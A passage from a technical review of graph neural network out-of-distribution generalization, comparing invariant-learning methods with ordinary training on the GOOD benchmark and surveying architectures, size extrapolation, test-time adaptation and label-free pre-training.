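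On artificial data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. On coloured digits, more varied environments raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for IRM, which is designed to exploit the variation, and almost as much for ordinary training (ERM), from 54% to 76%.

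## Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Most reported gains come from papers that introduced the winning method. In GOOD, by contrast, one team ran every method on the same data and used the same network for all methods on each dataset. The new methods beat ordinary training on some splits and did worse on others, but most comparisons show no clear difference.

### The comparison of 2022

Gui and colleagues originally compared ERM with seven other methods on graph prediction and eight on node prediction. ERM had the best OOD score on only one of the 34 shifted splits, GOOD-Motif by size under concept shift. GroupDRO came first on eight splits, VREx on seven and Mixup on six. But ERM would win only about four splits even if all the methods were equally good and the winner were random, so this is weaker evidence against ERM than it seems.

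Many of the margins are also tiny. On the four Arxiv splits, all five methods that compare environments (IRM, VREx, GroupDRO, DANN and Deep CORAL) score within 0.2 points of ERM. Gui and colleagues conclude that the algorithms of the time did not improve results significantly.

"GOOD: A Graph Out-of-Distribution Benchmark" describes Mixup's gains on node prediction as consistent, but Mixup beats ERM on only seven of the 14 node splits. On the concept split of GOOD-CBAS, it scores 64.6%, against 82.4% for ERM. EERM's results are also uneven. It scores 24.6% on the covariate split of WebKB, against 14.3% for ERM, but the difference is only about 13 web pages. On the covariate split of GOOD-CBAS, EERM trails ERM by 23 points, and on Arxiv it ran out of memory.

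### The leaderboard

GOOD's later leaderboard covers the 20 graph-level splits. Gui and colleagues searched a larger range of settings, chose settings by their average over three runs, and then tested each method in ten runs with OOD validation. They also added GSAT and both versions of CIGA, but tested CIGA on only 12 splits.

The leaderboard gives standard deviations, which help to separate real differences from luck. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

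$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

On GOOD-Motif by base under covariate shift, for example, the second version of CIGA scores 67.15 (standard deviation 8.19) and ERM scores 63.80 (standard deviation 10.36). The standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so CIGA's lead of 3.4 points could easily be luck. The next table counts a difference from ERM as clear if it is more than twice its standard error.

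| Method | Splits | Clearly better than ERM | No clear difference | Clearly worse than ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 19 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| VREx | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GroupDRO | 20 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Deep CORAL | 20 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| DANN | 20 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Mixup | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| DIR | 20 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| GSAT | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| CIGA, first version | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CIGA, second version | 12 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

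IRM has only 19 results because it failed to fit the training data on one split. In total, the methods clearly beat ERM in 24 comparisons, clearly lose to it in 45 and show no clear difference in 114. Roughly one comparison in 20 would show a clear difference by chance, so a few of the clear results are probably accidents.

A count of wins can mean little, as VREx shows. In 2022, Gui and colleagues took its seven first places as evidence of robustness. Six of these were on graph prediction, and the leaderboard no longer ranks VREx first on any of those six, although on two of them only GSAT, which was added later, scores higher. VREx does not differ clearly from ERM on any split.

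### Gains depend on the dataset and the shift

The subgraph methods differ from ERM much more often, sometimes scoring better and sometimes worse. The next table shows selected leaderboard scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Lower scores are better for ZINC only.

| Split | ERM | DIR | GSAT | CIGA, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV by size, concept | 61.91 (2.29) | 74.39 (1.45) | 56.96 (1.76) | 73.62 (1.33) |
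| HIV by size, covariate | 59.19 (2.29) | 57.67 (3.75) | 60.73 (2.39) | 59.55 (2.56) |
| Motif by base, covariate | 63.80 (10.36) | 39.99 (5.50) | 55.13 (5.41) | 67.15 (8.19) |
| Motif by size, covariate | 53.46 (4.08) | 44.83 (4.00) | 60.76 (5.94) | 54.42 (3.11) |
| Motif by size, concept | 70.83 (0.79) | 54.96 (9.32) | 59.00 (3.42) | 70.65 (4.81) |
| PCBA by scaffold, covariate | 17.11 (0.34) | 16.33 (0.39) | 16.45 (0.17) | – |
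| ZINC by scaffold, covariate | 0.180 (0.017) | 0.368 (0.064) | 0.142 (0.008) | – |

The largest gains over ERM are on the HIV dataset split by molecule size, under concept shift, where DIR leads by 12.5 points and CIGA by 11.7. DIR was already ahead there in 2022, scoring 72.6 against ERM's 63.3, but its in-distribution score was nine points lower than ERM's. One would expect this if DIR relies less on the spurious link between a molecule's size and its label.

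DIR's advantage disappears when the same feature undergoes covariate shift instead of concept shift. Gui and colleagues attribute this to DIR's swaps, which do not create new domains. Even under concept shift, DIR is not reliably better than ERM. It clearly beats ERM on three of the ten splits and clearly loses on five, including Motif split by size.

Compared with ERM, GSAT reduces the error on all four ZINC splits by 9% to 22%, while DIR roughly doubles it. But GSAT is clearly worse than ERM on three of the four PCBA splits, although both datasets consist of molecules and are split by the same two features. Even on GOOD-Motif, where every graph has a separable part that determines the label, DIR and GSAT each do clearly worse than ERM on three of the four splits.

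Most differences on PCBA are small. Under covariate shift in scaffold, all nine methods score between 16.3 and 17.2. Repeated runs there give nearly the same result, so GSAT's deficit of 0.66 points is statistically clear, though it would hardly matter to a chemist.

### One method, three scores

Results for the same method can differ enough between papers to change the verdict on it. The next table compares three sources for GOOD-Motif, split by base, under covariate shift. The third is the paper in which Shen and colleagues introduced MPHIL.

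| Method | GOOD, 2022 | Leaderboard | Shen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.66 | 63.80 (10.36) | 60.93 (2.11) |
| IRM | 70.65 | 59.93 (11.46) | 64.94 (4.85) |
| VREx | 71.47 | 66.53 (4.04) | 61.59 (6.58) |
| DIR | 61.50 | 39.99 (5.50) | 64.39 (2.02) |

DIR is seven points behind ERM in the first source, 24 behind in the second and three ahead in the third. Random seeds alone are unlikely to explain these differences, since DIR's averages in the other two sources are about four standard deviations above its leaderboard score. The choice between ID and OOD validation cannot explain the drop from the first source to the second, because both sets of results use OOD validation.

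Tuning may be part of the reason. The leaderboard's larger search coincided with a *rise* in DIR's score on the concept split by base, from 72.1 to 83.0. But a search selects the settings that do best in validation, and in the covariate split, settings that work on the star bases used for validation may fail on the paths used for testing. Gui and colleagues also updated the datasets in the meantime, and none of the three sources isolates the cause.

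Shen and colleagues used five seeds and a four-layer GIN. They say in one place that they took the best parameters for the competing methods from the original papers, and in another that they tuned those methods with their own grid search.

Even the standard deviation of ERM's results depends on the source. It is 10.4 points on the leaderboard and 2.1 in the paper by Shen and colleagues. A five-point gain looks like noise using the leaderboard's figure but substantial using the paper's.

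ERM can also improve without any new method. On ZINC split by scaffold, under covariate shift, its error was 0.1995 in 2022, 0.1802 on the leaderboard and 0.1660 in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* gives all methods the same architecture and settings, which makes the comparison uniform but can disadvantage a method that needs different settings.

### Scores that travel between papers

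Some published comparisons combine new results with old ones. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, which introduced IDG, and *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Qiu, Zou and Wang, 2026) both present their main results as coming from three rounds. But their GOOD scores for ERM, VREx and Deep CORAL match the ten-run leaderboard to the last digit, including the standard deviations.

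Shen and colleagues write that they ran the competing methods themselves, but their HIV scores for ERM, IRM, VREx, Deep CORAL, DIR and GSAT match the leaderboard exactly. Their single row for CIGA combines the second version's result on the scaffold split with the first version's result on the size split.

Reusing published scores saves computation, but the old and new results may come from different networks and tuning budgets. It can also spread errors. Qiu and colleagues list LECI at 73.2% on Motif by base, whereas the 2023 paper that introduced LECI reports 84.6%. The higher score would have put LECI, which uses environment labels, ahead of both IDG and Qiu and colleagues' new method on that split. The LECI scores for Motif by size and coloured digits match in the two papers.

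A similar discrepancy affects MPHIL's lead on Motif by size. Shen and colleagues' scores for CIGA, GSAT and DIR match those in the LECI paper to one decimal place, but their ERM score is 46.6%, compared with 56.6% in the LECI paper. A difference of exactly ten points looks like a copying error, though it could have another cause. MPHIL scores 58.4%, so its lead over ERM is 11.8 or 1.8 points, depending on which ERM score is correct.

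The reason for one discrepancy is known. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) introduced EQuAD, which first learns spurious features without using the labels and then trains a second network not to rely on them. The paper compares EQuAD with GALA on the artificial three-class graphs from GALA's own experiments, but leaves out GALA's data-sampling step, on the grounds that this makes the comparison fair.

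| Method | Motif 0.8, base 0.7 | Motif 0.8, base 0.9 | Motif 0.7, base 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALA, original paper | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| GALA without sampling | 83.7 | 62.3 | 49.7 |
| EQuAD | 82.8 | 75.8 | 72.0 |

EQuAD beats GALA by 14 and 22 points on the two harder datasets when GALA runs without its sampling step, but the full version of GALA is slightly ahead on all three datasets. Removing the step may be reasonable for comparing the two training objectives. It is less useful for choosing between the methods, because anyone using GALA could include the step.

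### The best results of 2025 and 2026

E2A, the method of Qiu and colleagues, first trains a GNN in the ordinary way, together with a second network that generates artificial graph vectors for each class. It then shifts these vectors towards regions where the classifier is less confident, and trains the GNN to give them their original labels with more confidence. It does not look for an invariant subgraph.

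The table compares E2A, MPHIL and IDG with the leaderboard's ERM on five covariate splits.

| Split | ERM (10 runs) | MPHIL (5 runs) | IDG (3 runs) | E2A (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif by base | 63.80 (10.36) | 76.23 (4.89) | 82.53 (3.28) | 77.43 (4.12) |
| Motif by size | 53.46 (4.08) | 58.43 (3.15) | 73.23 (3.21) | 77.96 (2.36) |
| Coloured digits | 27.82 (3.24) | 41.29 (3.85) | 55.32 (3.67) | 52.17 (3.43) |
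| HIV by scaffold | 69.55 (2.39) | 73.94 (1.77) | 73.24 (0.68) | 73.31 (1.27) |
| HIV by size | 59.19 (2.29) | 66.84 (1.09) | 67.44 (2.32) | 67.54 (2.63) |

For MPHIL on HIV by scaffold, the table uses the score that Shen and colleagues report with standard deviations; their main results list 74.69. All 15 gains are larger than ERM's standard deviation and more than twice the standard error of the difference, so lucky seeds are unlikely to explain them. On the two HIV splits, the gains recover about a third of ERM's drop from ID to OOD data.

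The gains could still come partly from differences in networks, tuning or data versions, which the spread between runs does not measure. The papers' figures are also not always consistent. In IDG's ablation study, ERM's score for Motif by base is 53.46%, the leaderboard's result for Motif by *size*.

The evidence that one of the new methods beats another is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues report that E2A has the best score on 12 of 13 splits, but they leave IDG out of the comparison, although all three also worked on IDG. With IDG included, E2A leads on seven splits and IDG on six, often by a few tenths of a point.

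All three papers use only GOOD's covariate splits, and good results there may not carry over to concept shift. On Motif split by size, GSAT beats ERM by seven points under covariate shift but loses by 12 under concept shift. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (October 2026) does use a concept split of GOOD-Motif, but it trains a GCN without class labels, freezes it, and fits a linear classifier to its output, with three seeds. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those on the leaderboard, where GIN learns from the labels throughout.

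### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would run every method on the same version of the data, with the same network and the same number of tuning attempts. Shen and colleagues list ranges for four of MPHIL's settings, which give 108 possible combinations per dataset. Researchers could try as many combinations of learning rate, network size and stopping point for ordinary training (ERM).

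How much ERM would gain from tuning is uncertain. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, tuned models specifically for OOD performance. Error fell by 60% for density and 23% for heat of formation, but there was no meaningful improvement overall. An untuned baseline may therefore be adequate for one property and misleading for another.

The number of runs should depend on how much the results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods whose results both have standard deviation $s$, one needs about

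$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each. With ERM's leaderboard spread on Motif by base, detecting a three-point gain would take about 190 runs per method. On HIV by scaffold, seven would be enough for a gain of 3.7 points, which is about what IDG and E2A report from three runs each.

Papers should also say which validation data they used to choose settings and checkpoints, and ideally give results for both ID and OOD validation. They should report ID scores alongside OOD scores. On the HIV data, for example, DIR scores nine points below ERM on molecules similar to those in the training set, so a chemist working with such molecules would have little reason to choose it. If a paper reuses published scores, it should say so and give their source and number of runs.

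## Do architecture, pre-training or adaptation help more than invariance?

Invariant learning changes the training objective, which made no clear difference in most comparisons on GOOD's leaderboard. Researchers have also tried changing the network's architecture, pre-training it without labels, and adapting to the test graph. These alternatives address different shifts and need different data.

| Approach | Where the evidence is best | Needs besides labelled training graphs |
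|---|---|---|
| Another architecture | New colours, bases and sizes in artificial data | Nothing |
| Matching the network to an algorithm | Larger graphs | A known algorithm for the task |
| Adapting to the test graph | Changes in which classes link to each other | The unlabelled test graph |
| Pre-training without class labels | New kinds of molecules when labels are scarce | A division of the graphs into environments |

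### Attention and the order of operations

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, changed one component of a GCN at a time and tested each version on 11 of GOOD's 14 node-level splits. They chose settings by ID validation. A GCN layer alternates two operations, averaging over neighbours and transforming the result with learned weights:

$$Z^{(l)}=\sigma\big(\hat A\,Z^{(l-1)}W^{(l)}\big)$$

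GAT keeps this structure but learns how much weight each neighbour gets in $\hat A$. Decoupled networks separate the two operations. SGC does all the averaging first and then transforms the result. APPNP reverses the order, so it first computes a prediction $H$ for each node from the node's own features and then spreads these predictions along the edges:

$$Z^{(k+1)}=(1-\beta)\,\hat A\,Z^{(k)}+\beta H$$

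When $\beta$ is above zero, each node keeps part of its own prediction. The table gives the average change in OOD accuracy relative to the GCN, in percentage points.

| Network | Splits improved | Covariate shift (5 splits) | Concept shift (6 splits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 10 of 11 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| SGC | 5 of 11 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| APPNP with $\beta=0$ | 9 of 11 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| APPNP | 9 of 11 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

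Decoupling helps reliably only if transformation comes before propagation, and most of the benefit is under concept shift. Even with that order there are exceptions, such as Arxiv split by degree under covariate shift, where APPNP scores 3.7 points below the GCN.

GOOD's version of the GCN ends with an extra linear layer that turns node vectors into class scores. Removing it improved accuracy on eight of the 11 splits. Guo and colleagues suggest that this layer adapts to the mix of labels in the training data, whereas averaging over neighbours has no parameters to overfit. To explain the effect of attention, they conjecture that GAT follows the information-bottleneck principle, which favours representations that drop unneeded detail about the input. They prove this only for a related form of attention.

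The proposed network, DGAT, transforms features first, then spreads the predictions with learned attention weights, and has no final linear layer. It beats six other architectures on nine of the 11 splits, but its median lead over the runner-up on those nine is only 0.2 points. The choice of architecture matters more on Elliptic, the network of Bitcoin transactions. A GCN without the final linear layer scores 50.9 there, and training it with EERM, which generates artificial environments, raises this to 54.0. DGAT scores 73.1 with ordinary training and 68.7 with EERM.

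### Graph transformers

The gains are much larger in a study of graph-level prediction. Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, trained three networks of similar size with ERM and six other methods. The first was GOOD's usual network, a GIN with a virtual node linked to all the others. The second used only attention between all pairs of nodes. The third, a hybrid called GPS, adds the outputs of message passing and attention in every layer. The table compares ERM's test score with the best score among all seven methods.

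| Network | Training | Coloured digits | Motif by size | Motif by base | Sentences by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | ERM | 28.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 69.6 |
| | Best of seven | 29.9 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 77.6 |
| Attention only | ERM | 23.4 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 78.2 |
| | Best of seven | 41.1 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 79.5 |
| Hybrid | ERM | 87.0 | 84.2 | 92.2 | 80.9 |
| | Best of seven | 89.3 | 84.2 | 92.2 | 81.1 |

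The special training methods add at most 2.2 points to the hybrid's score, even when the best method is picked by its test score, which favours them. Some make it worse. Mixup lowers the hybrid's accuracy on coloured digits to 56.4%, and VREx lowers it on Motif by base to 68.0%. With ordinary training, the hybrid outscores MPHIL, IDG and E2A, the 2025 and 2026 methods compared earlier, on both Motif splits and on coloured digits. It does so even though Niv and Rabin selected models by ID validation, which usually gives lower OOD scores.

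It is less clear that attention caused the gain on the motif problem. The attention-only network does not process edges. It learns about the graph's structure from random-walk encodings, which are extra node features that give the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after a given number of steps. After three steps, this probability is 1/4 in an isolated triangle and zero in a tree. Such features make it easy to detect that a node belongs to a house or a cycle, and standard message passing cannot compute all of them. The comparison does not include a GIN with the same encodings, so the encodings could explain much of the gain.

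They do not explain the results on coloured digits, where the attention-only network is only 46.4% accurate even on familiar colours. Niv and Rabin credit the hybrid's ability to combine local and distant information, but this does not explain why a new colour hardly affects it. On sentences, the hybrid has no clear advantage, since Gui and colleagues reported 81.3% for a GIN with OOD validation. All four splits involve covariate shift, so the study doesn't test whether a hybrid would avoid relying on a base that predicts the label in training.

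There is also no general rule for choosing a network. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) describe more than 200 architectures with one equation and conclude that finding the best one for a given dataset remains an empirical problem. In the experiments of Van Langendonck and colleagues, for example, GPS was slightly less accurate on larger graphs when it assigned nodes to communities, but not when it counted triangles.

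### Why small graphs can teach the wrong rule

Yehudai and colleagues use $d$-patterns to explain failures on larger graphs. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature. Its $d$-pattern consists of its $(d-1)$-pattern and the number of its neighbours that have each $(d-1)$-pattern. If all nodes have the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours. In the line a–b–c, the 2-pattern of node a is degree 1 with one neighbour of degree 2.

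A GNN with $d$ rounds of message passing gives the same output for all nodes with the same $d$-pattern. It therefore cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. For any finite list of $d$-patterns and any choice of output for each, some GNN with $d+2$ layers produces those outputs. Training on small graphs determines the outputs only for the patterns that occur in them. If no training node had eight neighbours, a network that counts edges by adding up degrees could return 3 for a node of degree 3 but 50 for a node of degree 8.

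For node prediction, Yehudai and colleagues prove that a network can be wrong on any set of patterns that is rare, but not necessarily absent, in training, however common it is in the test graphs. Suppose each pair of nodes has a 10% chance of being linked. About 4% of nodes have 16 or more neighbours in graphs of 100 nodes, compared with about 85% in graphs of 200 nodes. A network trained on the smaller graphs that is wrong only on these nodes would have a training error of about 4%.

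Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, does not reliably help here. In the edge-counting task, the solution that works at every graph size generally does not have the smallest weights, whether measured by their absolute values (the L1 norm) or their squares (the L2 norm).

Uneven degrees make the problem worse. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained networks to predict how dynamical systems evolve on graphs of 64 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192. Errors grew with graph size where a few hubs had far more neighbours than the other nodes, and grew less where degrees were more even.

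One remedy is to include some larger graphs in training. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) estimated a graphon (a map of edge probabilities) for each class and sampled artificial graphs from it. Adding 1% of graphs that were on average twice as large reduced test error when the training and test sizes differed most. Moving much of the training budget to large graphs lowered the error on large graphs but raised it on small ones.

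### A network that learns the shortest-path algorithm

Adding data cannot guarantee correct answers at every size. For one task, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove that training can provide such a guarantee. The task is to find the length of the shortest route from a source to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating one update:

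$$d_v^{(k)}=\min_{u\in N(v)}\big\{d_u^{(k-1)}+w_{uv}\big\}$$

Here $d_v^{(k)}$ is the shortest distance to node $v$ found after $k$ steps, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The neighbours $N(v)$ include $v$ itself at a distance of zero, so a node can keep its old value. Suppose s is the source and the edges are s–a (length 4), s–b (1), b–a (2) and a–c (3).

| Step | s | a | b | c |
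|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

In the second step, the value at node a becomes 3, the smallest of its old value of 4, 0 + 4 through s, and 1 + 2 through b. The update at node c still uses a's old value and gives 4 + 3 = 7, which the third step corrects to 6.

Nerem and colleagues use a GNN with the same structure:

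$$h_v^{(\ell)}=f_{\text{up}}\Big(\min_{u\in N(v)}f_{\text{agg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)},w_{uv}\big),\ h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

where $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small neural networks. Taking a minimum has an advantage over adding up the neighbours. An extra neighbour changes the result only if it offers a shorter route, so a node with hundreds of neighbours doesn't produce unusually large values.

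The simplest version has five parameters. It multiplies the neighbour's distance by $p$ and the edge length by $q$, adds $b_1$, takes the minimum, multiplies by $w$ and adds $b_2$. Apart from the function that replaces negative values by zero, this is the Bellman–Ford update whenever

$$wp=1,\qquad wq=1,\qquad wb_1+b_2=0$$

for example with $p=q=2$, $w=1/2$ and no constants. Eight training graphs are enough to enforce these equations approximately, and each is only a path of one or two edges. Any setting of the five parameters that nearly fits the eight graphs must therefore nearly perform the update on every graph.

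Larger networks can fit a few small graphs in many other ways. To exclude these, Nerem and colleagues add a penalty $\eta$ for every non-zero parameter. To learn $K$ steps, a network with $L$ layers, whose internal networks have $m$ layers each, needs at least $mL+mK+K$ non-zero parameters to fit the chosen training graphs. If $m$, $L$ and $K are all 2, the minimum is ten. Bellman–Ford fits the graphs perfectly with exactly the minimum number, and the proof shows that any other perfect fit with the same number of non-zero parameters has the same form. If the penalised loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, and $\eta$ is small enough, every distance the network computes lies between $1-M\varepsilon$ and $1+M\varepsilon$ times the correct value for those $K$ steps, where $M$ is the number of nodes that count towards the training loss. With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the error is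 at most 1% on a graph of any size.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of non-zero parameters, so the experiments penalise the sum of the parameters' absolute values. After training on two Bellman–Ford steps, the test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The test graphs ranged from triangles to complete graphs of up to 200 nodes. A second experiment used sparse random graphs with about five neighbours per node.

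| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, with penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

The six-step columns come from running the trained two-step network three times in sequence. In a single run, the error barely depends on graph size even without the penalty, so the architecture seems to provide much of the ability to handle larger sparse graphs. The penalty matters most when the network runs repeatedly, because small errors would otherwise accumulate.

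The result depends on knowing the algorithm in advance, both to choose the architecture and to design the training graphs. Nobody has such an algorithm for predicting a paper's subject or a molecule's toxicity. The result also doesn't contradict Yehudai and colleagues' finding about small weights. That finding concerns a different task and a network that sums, trained on graphs that lack variety. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) continues this work with a differentiable penalty, and tests networks trained on two or three Bellman–Ford steps on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) analyses networks that can run for more rounds on larger graphs. Its error bounds separate how far information travels from how accurate each update is.

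### Adapting to the unlabelled test graph

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the test graph, using that graph's features and edges. Invariant learning does not use this information, so a higher score for adaptation does not show that it is the better method for someone who has to finalise the model before seeing the test graph. The information is often available in practice, for example when a company applies a fraud detector to a new country's transactions.

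Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Matcha*, explain why methods developed for images often do little when a graph's links change. They study a model with two classes, whose nodes have the feature vectors $\mu$ and $-\mu$ plus random noise. The network adds $\gamma$ times the average of the neighbours' features to a node's own. If each node has $d$ neighbours, a share $h$ of them from its own class, a classifier trained on a graph with $h$ above one half has an accuracy of

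$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+\gamma^2}}\,\big(1+\gamma(2h-1)\big)\,\|\mu\|\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weight is $\gamma=d(2h-1)$. The next table applies these formulas with $\|\mu\|=1$ to a network trained at $d=10$ and $h=0.8$, for which the best weight is 6.

| Test graph | Accuracy with $\gamma=6$ | Best $\gamma$ | Accuracy with best $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
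| Same as training | 98% | 6 | 98% |
| Fewer neighbours ($d=2$) | 85% | 1.2 | 91% |
| Lower homophily ($h=0.6$) | 85% | 2 | 88% |
| Neighbours uninformative ($h=0.5$) | 68% | 0 | 84% |
| Mostly links between classes ($h=0.2$) | 11% | −6 | 98% |

When homophily falls to 0.6, changing $\gamma$ recovers only three of the 13 accuracy points lost, because the neighbours become less informative. When it falls to 0.2, the neighbours are as informative as they were before the drop, and a negative weight restores full accuracy.

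According to the same theory, a shift in node features mainly misplaces the boundary between the classes, which adjusting the final classifier can repair. A moderate fall in degree or homophily mixes the classes' representations, and a new classifier doesn't help. Real networks do not follow this division strictly. Ness and colleagues found that retraining only the final layer often produced most of the gain on low-homophily nodes.

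Matcha has no labels with which to find the best $\gamma$. It takes the network's current predictions, measures how spread out the representations are within each predicted class, and adjusts $\gamma$ to reduce

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PIC}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}+\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$ is the variance within the predicted classes and $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$ the variance between them. It then makes new predictions and repeats the process. The loss is low whenever the classes are well separated, even if their names are swapped. In the last row of the table, where the network starts at 11%, nothing in the loss would correct the swap.

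Matcha's accuracy gains depend on how strongly the links have changed. On two datasets with artificial links, where homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.2, it raises accuracy from 65.7% to 79.0% (Syn-Cora) and from 37.8% to 69.8% (Syn-Products). On versions of Twitch and Arxiv from which Bao and colleagues had deleted some same-class edges, the gains are 0.6 and 0.7 points. Each round of adaptation adds 11.9% to prediction time.

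Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that homophily is a single number, although the mix of neighbouring classes can change in many ways. Their method, TSA, gives each message from a node of class $j$ to a node of class $i$ the weight

$$\gamma_{ij}=\frac{P^{\text{train}}(j\mid i)}{P^{\text{test}}(j\mid i)}$$

where $P(j\mid i)$ is the share of class $j$ among the neighbours of class $i$. If class A had 80% A and 20% B neighbours in training but has equal shares in the test graph, messages from A get a weight of 1.6 and those from B a weight of 0.4, which restores the original proportions. TSA needs a stored table of the training shares, though not the training graph itself. It estimates the test shares from its own predictions and reweights only edges between nodes whose classes it predicts with confidence. It also adjusts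 the balance between a node's own features and its neighbours', and then applies an existing adaptation method to the classifier.

In one experiment, networks are trained on papers from the US or China to predict publication venue, then tested on papers from other countries. Over ten such transfers, the unadapted network averages 28.5%. T3A, a method that ignores the graph and assigns each node to the most similar class prototype, raises this to 42.8%. Adding TSA, the structural part of the adaptation, brings it to 43.9%, so TSA contributes about one point of the 15-point gain. TSA contributes far more on artificial graphs in which only the neighbours' classes change. In the harder of two such tests, the unadapted network scores 61.1%, T3A 59.8%, and TSA with T3A 81.1%.

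Adaptation can also make a model worse. On all six transfers from older to newer Arxiv papers, TSA with T3A scores below the unadapted network, while TSA with TENT, which adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, scores higher on four of them. But on one particle-physics task, TENT alone reduces the F1 score from 57.5 to 0.04, and adding TSA raises it only to 6.1. A user without test labels cannot directly check which combination will help. Hsu and colleagues also report little benefit when features change much more than links do.

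### Pre-training without class labels

Yehudai and colleagues trained networks to recognise local patterns in large unlabelled graphs while learning the actual task from small labelled ones. On real datasets, this raised accuracy on large graphs by an average of 4%. Like test-time adaptation, the method requires unlabelled graphs from the test domain.

*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* does not require them. Its method, SCARCE, starts with reconstruction, in which an encoder compresses each training graph into vectors and a decoder has to recover the graph from them. A network trained to classify can ignore the motif if the base predicts the label. A network trained to reconstruct has to represent both:

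$$I(Z;C\mid S,\xi)\ \ge\ H(C\mid S,\xi)-L_{\text{rec}}$$

$Z$ is the representation, $C$ the part that determines the label, $S$ the spurious part, $\xi$ everything else and $L_{\text{rec}}$ the reconstruction loss. The same bound holds with $C$ and $S$ exchanged. A low loss therefore ensures that $Z$ retains information about both, but the linear classifier that SCARCE later fits to the labels may still rely on $S$ instead of $C$.

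To discourage this, SCARCE adds an adversary that predicts the environment, as in DANN, and trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uniform. To a first approximation, this shrinks the direction that distinguishes the environments by a factor $\varepsilon$. Shrinking removes no information, and a classifier can compensate with a larger weight, so it has an effect only if training penalises weights. If squared weights are penalised at a rate $\lambda$, the effective penalty on that direction rises to $\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. For example, halving the direction's length doubles the weight the classifier needs and quadruples the penalty.

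In an experiment on GOOD-Motif under concept shift, OOD accuracy depended heavily on the final layer. Ordinary training reached 73.0%. When the researchers took the same network's representations after only ten passes through the data and refitted the final layer on data without the misleading correlation, accuracy was 87.5%. A network trained only to reconstruct graphs reached 90.7% with the same refitting. Refitting requires labelled examples in which motif and base are balanced, so it requires knowing which feature is spurious.

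SCARCE does not need balanced data, but it gains less. With a GCN, it scores 69.6% on that dataset, compared with 65.9% for reconstruction alone and 70.1% for RGCL, an earlier label-free method. The SCARCE paper's GCN trained on labels scores only 53.0%, but this is a weak baseline, since a GIN trained on labels reached 81.4% in GOOD.

The results on molecules are more useful to a chemist with few measurements. On DrugOOD, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels, SCARCE beat the other label-free methods in 17 of 18 settings. With 20% of the labels, its ROC-AUC averaged 66.6 (out of 100), against 63.9 for the best competitor and 59.3 for reconstruction alone. So most of its advantage over plain reconstruction comes from confusing the adversary, which is itself a form of training for invariance. The comparison includes no network trained on all the labels. On one of the six splits, EC50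 by size, SCARCE scored 62.8, while earlier papers reported 61.6 and 65.2 for ERM with full labels.

DrugOOD has no suitable environment labels within its training data, so the researchers clustered the molecules by their representations from another pre-trained network. This works only if the clusters reflect something irrelevant to the label. If they separated molecules by the functional group responsible for a property, SCARCE would shrink the direction the classifier needs. On the paper's artificial data, error on the test distribution rose when the environment direction and the label direction coincided.

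## Does a model that stays accurate on new graphs also stay fair?

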